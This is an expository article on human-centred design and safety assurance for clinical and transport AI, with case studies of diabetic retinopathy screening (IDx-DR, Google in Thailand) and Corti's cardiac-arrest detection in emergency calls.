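# Human-centred AI design in medicine and transport: case studies in safety assurance

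## Human-centred design, human factors and safety cases

Artificial intelligence now advises clinicians, drives vehicles and assists their operators, often where a mistake can injure or kill. In human-centred design, the designers of such a system start by studying its users, their tasks and their surroundings, and test the system with those users repeatedly. Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A project can do one without the other. For example, a design team may know its users well but never write down why the product is safe, and a safety engineer may show that software meets its specification without asking whether a tired nurse will act on its output. Human factors is the study of how people, tools, tasks and organisations interact, and the use of that knowledge to design for safe performance. It provides much of the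 link between human-centred design and safety assurance.

### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

ISO 9241-210 is an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on human-centred design. The current second edition is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It sets out four activities and applies to interactive systems ranging from vending machines to industrial process control.

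The designers begin by studying the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment. ISO includes the physical, social and organisational environment, so the context for a hospital alert covers both the lighting on the ward and the staffing of a night shift. The designers then write user requirements, settling trade-offs where they conflict. Next they produce designs, which may start as rough prototypes and end as a working interface, and evaluate them against the requirements through user tests, inspection and long-term monitoring. If the results are poor, they return to an earlier step, sometimes the first. ISO insists on repetition because nobody can fully specify a complex interaction at the outset, and many needs emerge only when users see a possible solution.

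ISO defines users broadly, including people who rely on a system's output and those who maintain it. It uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a design also affects people who never operate it, such as patients and pedestrians. Usability is always relative to specified users, goals and context, so an infusion pump that specialists find easy to use in a quiet operating theatre has not been shown to be usable in the back of an ambulance. ISO states that the standard does not address health or safety in detail, so a team could work through the whole design cycle and still leave a serious hazard unexamined.

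### The work system

Human factors extends the study of a product to the work system in which it is used: the people, tasks, tools, physical setting and organisation. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), attributes outcomes to interactions among these elements rather than to any single one. Healthcare analysts often organise such a study with the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which lists the elements of a clinical work system and links them to care processes and, through these, to outcomes for patients and staff.

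In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) considered a hypothetical infusion pump that would learn an intensive-care patient's insulin needs and adjust the dose by itself. They mapped the current work task by task, examined how people might fail at it with the help of an anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist, and interviewed ten more clinicians. They learned that nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has prescribed it and get the paperwork afterwards. This breaks the protocol, but it keeps the unit running and gets the drug to the patient. A pump that would not start without an electronic order would block this practice, and the nurses would probably find another workaround. Human factors specialists call the protocol "work-as-imagined" and what the nurses do "work-as-done".

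CIEHF also identifies a less visible loss. A second nurse currently double-checks the infusion, and the two nurses often use this time to teach and discuss. If an autonomous pump took over the check, they would lose that opportunity. A trial that measured only how well the pump controlled blood sugar would miss both effects.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

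Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and controlling the plant takes more skill than usual. An operator summoned by an alarm also lacks a feel for the current state of the process and has no time to develop one. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

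Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not ensure attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

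She recommended building automation that fails obviously, giving operators regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and automating the response to failures that develop within seconds. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all. She also suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

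The paper's argument draws on plant experience and earlier experiments. It has lasted, although the paper does not measure how often these breakdowns happen. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three domains to find where the ironies persist. The argument applies almost word for word to a driver whose car steers itself, but probably less strongly to a doctor who still examines the patient and receives a second opinion from software, since that doctor's skills stay in use.

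SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, has a standard scale for the division of labour between driver and vehicle, with six levels of driving automation.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Supervises at all times |
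| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | Need not be ready to take over |
| 5 | Performs the whole driving task wherever a person could drive | Need not be ready to take over |

Level 2 is driver assistance, and from Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system. A higher level means that the machine does more of the driving, not that the vehicle is safer. The difficulties Bainbridge described are greatest in the middle of the scale, where someone who is not driving must either watch continuously or be ready to resume driving.

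### Bias, complacency and fatigue

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation did not flag, despite contrary evidence. CIEHF treats the two as one phenomenon, but the distinction is useful to designers. A complacent driver has stopped looking at the road, whereas a radiologist with automation bias looks at the scan but trusts the software's verdict over what the scan shows.

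Sujan and colleagues cite evidence of both. In a 2019 study of an automated car, drivers trained on its limitations were spending most of their time reading or using their smartphones within a week. In mammography, a computer algorithm could make radiologists worse at certain difficult cases that it had classified wrongly. This matters a great deal for assurance because it means that an algorithm's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of a clinician who uses it. CIEHF also warns against naming automation bias as the cause of an accident after the event. Hindsight makes the correct action look obvious, and the label can distract investigators from the design that made the error likely.

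Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts because many are irrelevant or false. When the dangerous event is rare, even a fairly accurate alert can be false most of the time. For example, a hypothetical alert warns ward nurses when a patient on opioid painkillers is breathing dangerously slowly. It has a sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) of 98% and a specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) of 95%. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 10 have the problem, it produces about 10 correct alerts and about 50 false ones (5% of 990). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about one in six. A nurse who has learned that about five in six alerts are false may reasonably finish another task before responding, but in about one in six cases the patient is breathing dangerously slowly.

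### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a condition, such as a missed diagnosis or a vehicle failing to stop, that can lead to harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A safety requirement states what must hold for the risk to stay acceptable, in terms precise enough to check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

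For the breathing alert, the hazard is that a patient's breathing slows and nobody comes. The hospital might require a nurse to reach the bedside within three minutes in at least 95% of episodes of slowed breathing. Software cannot meet that requirement alone, so the engineers divide it between the device and the nurses. If the device raises a timely alert in 98% of episodes, and a nurse responds promptly to 97% of those alerts, a nurse arrives in time in 0.98 × 0.97 of episodes, or just over 95%.

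The safety case's main claim would be that the alert keeps the risk from slowed breathing acceptably low on this hospital's surgical wards at their present staffing. Several smaller claims would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The device raises a timely alert in 98% of episodes | Tests on recordings from these wards that the developers kept out of training |
| A nurse responds promptly to 97% of those alerts | Timed drills on ordinary day and night shifts, then response times from a trial on two wards |
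| Nurses still find the patients whom the device misses | Records showing that nurses keep up their scheduled checks after the alert arrives |
| Staff notice when the device itself has failed | Trials with flat batteries and loose sensors |

If alert fatigue cuts prompt responses to 70%, the success rate drops to about 69%, and even a perfect detector would raise it only to 70%. A developer who responded with a more sensitive algorithm that produced more false alarms could easily make things worse. Only the first row of the table concerns the algorithm's performance, while the other three depend on how people work.

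Writing such an argument down forces people to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, value it for that reason, but they see two difficulties with AI that advises clinicians. If the clinician makes the final decision, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the clinician is part of the system. A safety case finished before deployment may also go out of date, because introducing the software changes the clinical setting that the case described. They therefore want developers to keep revising the argument with data from practice. For the breathing alert, a cut in night staffing would be enough reason to revise the argument.

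*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) records the use of safety cases for infusion pumps, road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste, and lists criticisms of them: too little guidance on how to build a sound argument, dependence on the surrounding regulatory culture, weak treatment of uncertainty, and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias seems the most serious for a commercial product, because the people who assemble the evidence usually want to find the product safe. A reader should therefore look for tests that could have shown the safety claim to be false.

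### Two methods from York

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), explains how to build a safety case for a single machine-learning component, such as the part of a car's software that finds pedestrians in a camera image. The team first decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, then turns them into requirements that it can test a model against. It then assures the training data, the training of the model, the verification of the finished model and its integration into the larger system. Each of these six stages produces evidence and a section of the safety argument, for which the guidance supplies a pattern. A bad result at one stage can require the team to revisit another. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for pedestrian emergency braking,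 reports that the full process has 34 evidence documents.

The least familiar step is translating requirements about the world into requirements for the model, and every later step depends on getting this right. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. A neural network that draws boxes on images does not represent crossings, so the engineers restate the requirement in terms of the boxes. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

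The same guidance tells teams to consider human oversight, including automation bias, when deciding how strict the component's requirements should be. For a cancer-screening model, they must record how closely an independent clinician checks the output. But an AMLAS argument assumes that the requirements passed down from the wider system are correct, and leaves the proof to that system's safety case. A team could therefore complete all six stages based on a wrong guess about how carefully clinicians check the output.

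A companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, addresses the wider system and is now at version 1.1 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which draws on SACE for its own method, describes an iterative, eight-stage process that derives safety requirements from analysis of the system in its environment. SACE is for systems that can make decisions without direct human control, so it suits a driverless taxi better than an alert that a nurse can ignore.

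### What counts as human-centred

York's research programme also funded demonstrator projects that tested assurance in practice. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 of them in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*. Seven were from health and social care, four were automotive, three were maritime, and the rest were from manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, agriculture and quarrying. The review looked for places where the project teams had taken a human-centred approach and places where one would have helped.

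Preston and colleagues found that the term "human-centred" was used in several senses, and that many studies assumed a technology was human-centred if it directly affected people. They argue that a human-centred project should study the interactions among all the elements of the work system: how people would use the technology, for what purposes and in what conditions, and how workload, staffing and skills would help or hinder them. Of the 22 projects, only ASSIST, which concerned AI in ambulance call handling, applied a method for understanding this wider system.

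The team on one of the automotive projects built a neural network to predict how a driver would take over from an automated car, involved users in the evaluation and described the resulting framework as human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagree with that label. They consider the project's focus on the interaction between a person and the AI too narrow, because it leaves out how the technology will fit into everything around it.

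The objection holds for user testing in general. People in a test can react only to the tasks and conditions designers thought to include. Nurses trying out the breathing alert in a quiet room could confirm that they understand the screen and like the sound. They would not discover that at night one nurse covers two bays, or that the alert goes to a phone left in a drawer. Designers learn such things by studying the ward, which is why ISO puts the context of use first and evaluation with users fourth.

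The count of one in 22 is strict. The infusion-pump study by Sujan and colleagues, from another of the projects, also mapped clinical tasks and interviewed staff about the system around the pump. Several projects used hazard-analysis methods that cover more than a single component. The reviewers belong to the university that ran the programme, judged the projects after the fact, and report no data on whether the more human-centred ones led to safer systems. Their review is good evidence that developers use the term loosely, but not of how much harm this does.

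Preston and colleagues propose a human-centred assurance framework to work alongside AMLAS and SACE, but in 2025 they were still gathering its initial requirements. The questions for the ten cases that follow, five from medicine and five from transport, are simpler. What did the developers know about the users and their work before they built the system, and how did that knowledge shape the design? What evidence of safety did they gather, and did it cover the people as well as the software? What happened when the system went into use?

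## Screening for diabetic eye disease in American and Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can progress for years without symptoms, so doctors screen for it in order to treat it before the patient loses sight. Less than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

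Two companies have built software that reads retinal photographs in ordinary clinics. IDx, an American company, designed IDx-DR for primary-care practices that have no eye specialist. Google tested its system in Thailand, where nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists elsewhere. Both systems read clear photographs accurately, but unclear ones were a harder problem in both countries, and the two developers handled them differently.

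### Referrals and unreadable photographs

The earliest visible sign of retinopathy is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall. Bleeding and fatty deposits may follow. Fragile new vessels grow in the most advanced stage, called proliferative retinopathy. Fluid can also cause macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision.

Screening determines who needs to see an eye specialist and how soon. The American guidance that Abràmoff and colleagues cite recommends yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or a mild form, closer follow-up for moderate disease, and immediate evaluation for anything worse or for macular oedema. Screening software needs a cut-off for referral. IDx-DR flags "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes macular oedema. Google's main accuracy study in Thailand measured detection of vision-threatening retinopathy,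 meaning severe or proliferative disease or macular oedema. The two systems' accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable.

The camera photographs the retina through the pupil. A narrow pupil lets in too little light, a cataract clouds the view, and a badly aimed camera misses part of the retina. A reader cannot tell from such a picture whether the eye is healthy or its disease is hidden, so the image is ungradable. Bright rooms narrow the pupil, which makes ungradable images more likely. Eye drops widen it but take up to half an hour to work.

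Patients with ungradable images differ systematically from other patients. Abràmoff and colleagues could not fully analyse 73 of the patients in their trial, either because the software returned no result or because the reference grading was missing. Nearly half of these patients had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of the others.

### IDx-DR in American primary care

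To use IDx-DR, a staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a tabletop camera and uploads them to a server. An image-quality algorithm checks within seconds whether they are sharp, well exposed and aimed at the right area. If not, the operator gets feedback and tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and can try up to three more times.

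When the photographs are good enough, a second algorithm looks for individual signs of disease, such as microaneurysms and bleeding, and combines its findings into one of two results. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor learns that the patient should either see an eye care professional or return for screening in 12 months. No specialist reads the photographs, so IDx-DR is an autonomous diagnostic system, unlike clinical decision support, where a clinician weighs the software's advice.

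Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, at 10 primary-care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training before the trial and none during it. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of retinal thickness. Readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's result.

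| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy and usable images. Most of the 25 it missed had less urgent disease. It caught all 16 proliferative cases and 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was under threat according to the reference photographs. When patients identified by the thickness scans are included, it caught 47 of 51.

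IDx had agreed performance targets with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including 85% sensitivity. The estimate of 87.2% exceeds that target, but the confidence interval extends below it, and the statistical test ruled out only a sensitivity under 75%. IDx paid for the trial, and the authors' affiliations include the company. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and withheld the images and results from IDx until the end.

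An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure of 87% to a more demanding reference standard, photographs taken by newly trained staff, and a less selected group of patients. A developer relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease, but it missed 13.

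### What the FDA authorised

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The agency's summary of the decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists an operator's failure to provide good enough images among the risks to health. The agency's measures against this risk are labelling, training and human factors validation testing.

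Before the trial, IDx developed the workflow and training materials through three rounds of user testing. It aimed for newly trained operators to get four good photographs from at least 80% of patients. In the trial, operators did so for about 96%, and the FDA accepted this as the final human factors validation. The trial therefore tested the operators, their training and the camera as well as the algorithm.

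The FDA also created a regulation for this type of device, section 886.1100 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Manufacturers must provide a training programme and test its effect on users' performance. Their instructions must explain how to take good photographs and how the user affects the device's accuracy.

According to the warnings for IDx-DR, a clinic that gets no result should retest the patient immediately or refer them. If the software still gives no result after dilating drops, the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract and should see an eye care provider.

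The evidence on human factors was good, but it showed only that staff could take the photographs, not that they would arrange referrals or that patients would go. The FDA also reasoned that because retinopathy progresses slowly, repeat screening would give the software further chances to catch a missed case. That is reasonable for patients who come back every year, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the schedule. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, objected that American and European approval rules focus mainly on accuracy and do not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. The conditions on IDx-DR go beyond accuracy, but they do not explicitly require better outcomes either.

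A primary-care doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot check the AI's result. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of the field, the manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians, which the review calls exceptional. This arrangement probably does not protect a practice that fails to act on a positive result.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

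In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in Thailand screened patients before and after Google's system arrived. Before it arrived, the nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment. Most felt able to recognise retinopathy but could not judge its severity. They emailed apparently normal pictures in batches to an ophthalmologist, who typically replied within one or two weeks. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports a longer wait of up to 10 weeks for a confirmed result. Google designed its system to give a result in about 10 minutes.

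The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe eye screenings and interview the nurses. A parallel study measured the system's accuracy. The nurses hoped to learn from the system, and several also wanted to show its results to doctors who dismissed their assessments.

The system sped up screening when it worked, but it often gave no result. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject photographs below a quality threshold. MIT Technology Review, reporting on the study by Beede and colleagues, said the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when they could see no disease in those images themselves.

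The original study protocol required patients with ungradable images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The system processed the photographs on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

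The Thai rejection rate counts individual images, while the much lower American figure of 4% counts patients for whom IDx-DR still gave no result after repeated attempts and eye drops, so the two are not directly comparable. At the first attempt, IDx-DR also rejected the photographs of about 35% of patients. Retakes alone solved the problem for about a third of these, and most of the others needed drops. IDx had planned for this in the workflow, the training and the trial, whereas in Thailand the rejections added work and travel to screening days that were already full.

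Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that Google's researchers responded to what they saw by changing the study protocol. Eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey, but the clinics again depended on specialists for these cases. In ISO's design cycle, the study of lighting, connections and travel belongs at the start. Google's fieldwork took place before any widespread deployment, but it examined a model that already had its quality threshold.

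### How an accurate system can fit badly

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported the accuracy of Google's system at nine primary-care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The analysis included 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%, so the system detected more of these cases with about the same rate of false alarms.

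These results are consistent with what the nurses experienced, because accuracy measures how often the system's readings are correct, while the nurses were dealing with missing readings, slow uploads and patients who had to travel. A strict quality threshold can even improve the accuracy figure while making things harder for the clinic. Suppose a system catches disease in 95 of 100 diseased patients with clear photographs, but in only 10 of 20 with blurred ones. Its sensitivity is 105 out of 120, or 87.5%. If its developers make it reject the blurred photographs and exclude those patients from the calculation, sensitivity rises to 95%, but 20 people with the disease now have no result.

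The IDx-DR figures show the same effect on a small scale. The system's 87% sensitivity excludes 10 patients who had more than mild retinopathy but no usable images. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. If the clinic refers all of them, as the instructions require, 88% of the patients with disease are referred. Failing to follow up an ungradable image is therefore a safety problem, though follow-up can create an access problem if healthy patients have to travel far for it.

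The Thai study's design also limits what it can show about ordinary use, because regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper arrangement using them might be less accurate. They describe the expected benefits, such as better attendance at referrals and less work for human graders, as "implied but unproven". They add that specialist care might not be available for the extra patients the system finds. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study.

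### Following 1,000 patients

The counts from the IDx-DR trial, scaled up to 1,000 patients, show where people with the disease can be lost.

| Result | Patients | Of whom have more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: refer | 279 | 203 |
| Negative: rescreen in 12 months | 682 | 29 |
| No usable images | 39 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 244 |

Twenty-nine patients have the disease but go home with a negative result. If the practice follows the instructions, it refers the 279 patients who test positive and the 39 without usable images. Of these 318 patients, 215 have the disease.

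Some of the 215 patients referred will not see a specialist. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with Automated Retinal Image Analysis* reports on an automated system in an American primary-care clinic serving low-income patients, where 55.4% of those referred attended a follow-up eye examination within a year. At that rate, about 119 of the 215 would see a specialist and 96 would not, so missed appointments would leave more than three times as many patients undiagnosed as the software's errors would.

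A perfect algorithm that could grade every image would refer all 244 patients with the disease, but at the same attendance rate only 135 of them would see a specialist, a gain of 16. Keeping the existing software and raising attendance to 80% would bring the number to 172. For a practice like this one, help with booking and transport could easily get more patients to a specialist than a better algorithm would.

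Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have no usable images, and that the disease is equally common among them. This rate for patients is hypothetical, but it roughly matches the share of images rejected in Thailand. Referrals rise from 318 to about 433, and the number of people referred who do not have the disease rises from 103 to about 214. If the clinic spares patients with ungradable images the journey by not referring them, it misses about 49 people with the disease, twice as many as the algorithm misses. Having a specialist look at the images first, as Google's researchers arranged, is a sensible solution if a specialist is available.

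The example has two weaknesses. IDx recruited some patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease, so an ordinary practice would see fewer true cases. Among patients recruited without this step, about 19% had more than mild retinopathy. The attendance rate also comes from a different clinic and might not apply to patients referred only because of a poor photograph.

### From screening to treatment

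IDx is now called Digital Diagnostics, and its IDx-DR system is called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics have the system. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, lists three systems with FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

Digital Diagnostics has also developed a version for a cheaper, handheld camera that needs only one photograph of each eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of this version at eight American primary-care sites. A portable camera could allow screening in more places, but poor images may become a problem again. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites evidence that the share of gradable images falls by about 20% when handheld cameras are used without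 dilating drops.

The choice of system matters because products with similar purposes can have very different false-positive rates. The Retinal Physician review describes a 2025 evaluation of eight systems on about 200,000 routine screening visits in north-east London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of proliferative disease, compared with 96.4% for human graders. But their false-positive rates among people with no visible retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. In England, where human graders check every positive result, the best system would remove 77% of visits from their queue and the worst 26%. In an American practice, where a positive result leads straight to a referral, a rate near the top of that range would fill specialists' appointments with people with no visible retinopathy.

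Evidence suggests that screening on the spot gets more patients examined. The same review cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere for one. Much of this large effect came from examining patients during a visit they were already making. Patients with a positive result still have to go to a specialist. In the low-income American clinic, 55.4% did so, compared with 18.7% in earlier years. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things at the clinic may also have changed.

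Neither figure measures how many patients were then treated, and it is treatment that saves their sight. England's national programme is better evidence that screening can prevent blindness. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. The programme relied on human graders and, by 2017–18, was screening 2.2 million people a year, 82.7% of those invited. Retinal Physician attributes such results to central organisation as well as to the photographs, and warns that treatment capacity has to grow along with screening. The United States has no such central programme, so a practice that uses LumineticsCore has to find out for itself whether the patients it refers are seen and treated.

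## Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls in Copenhagen and Wales

A cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, can kill within minutes. Corti, a Danish company, built clinical decision support software that analyses emergency calls as they happen and warns the call-taker of a possible arrest. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested the software on recordings and then in a randomised trial. The Welsh Ambulance Service later investigated whether it would be safe to use in Wales.

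### The call-taker's task

A bystander can keep some blood flowing with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is mainly pressing hard on the chest. A defibrillator can then restore a normal heart rhythm with an electric shock. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) describes the call-taker's role as recognising the arrest, on which everything else depends, sending help, guiding the caller through CPR and directing them to the nearest defibrillator.

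Each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the probability of survival by about 10%, according to the protocol for the Welsh project, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022). According to guidelines it cites, 50–70% of patients could survive if defibrillated within three to five minutes. In the UK, between 2.2% and 12% of patients survive to leave hospital.

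Call-takers cannot see the patient, and only about 1% of calls are about a cardiac arrest. Many patients also gasp for a while after collapsing, which a caller may mistake for breathing. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, call centre staff do not recognise at least 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's call-takers, who are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training, missed about 28% in 2014.

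### Results on recorded calls

Corti's software transcribes a call and uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. During a live call, it updates the estimate every second, using everything said so far, and can issue an alert when the probability passes a set threshold. A lower threshold would catch more arrests but produce more false alarms.

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) compared the software with what call-takers had done in 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest. They tested the software on recordings that had not been used to train it.

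| Measure | Software | Call-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.4% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

The software flagged 117 cardiac arrests that the call-takers had missed, but failed to flag 10 that they had recognised. Almost four in five of its alerts would have been false. Blomberg and colleagues therefore proposed using it to prompt call-takers to ask again about breathing and consciousness, and advised against letting it send ambulances by itself.

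These results describe the software working alone. Its accuracy was also measured using its classification at the end of each recording, which would be too late to help a caller. The researchers recommended a randomised trial to measure the effect on patients and on the ambulance service.

### The randomised trial

The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomised calls rather than call-takers, and only calls in which the software suspected an arrest. In half of them, a conspicuous warning appeared on the call-taker's main screen. In the other half, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not display the alert. Call-takers could ignore a warning, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance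 and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. They then used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to remove false alarms, and excluded some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same incident. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
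| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, calculated from the counts, runs from 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so a small benefit is still possible.

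The software performed about as well on live calls as on the recordings. Across the 169,049 calls it processed during the trial, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for call-takers, but its positive predictive value was 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for call-takers.

### Why accurate alerts changed so little

Part of the explanation is that the same arrests tended to be easy for both the software and the call-takers to recognise. In the trial, call-takers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged. The overlap also appears in the recordings, where call-takers had recognised 85% of the arrests that the software flagged but only 10 of the 146 that it missed.

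Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if call-takers had accepted every alert. They also analysed fewer than the planned 356 arrests per group. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

The alerts could still have helped, but call-takers failed to recognise 22 arrests even with the warning on the screen. When they did recognise an arrest, it took them an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds in the group whose alerts were hidden. The warning apparently did little to speed up their decisions.

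The trial did not investigate why the call-takers behaved as they did, so any explanation is conjecture. False alarms may be one reason, since 82% of the alerts shown were false. But the call centre saw only about five alerts a day in total, so call-takers seem more likely to have distrusted the alerts than to have been fatigued by their number. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the software gave no explanation of its predictions. A call-taker who disagreed with an alert could not find out what had triggered it.

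Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the call-takers more training. They also suggested that the trial may have underestimated the benefit of the alerts. The same people handled calls in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts what to listen for and done better on calls without them. Observing call-takers at work and interviewing them after they ignored alerts would have helped to separate these possibilities.

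If call-takers in both groups had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but the service would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, which may be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances.

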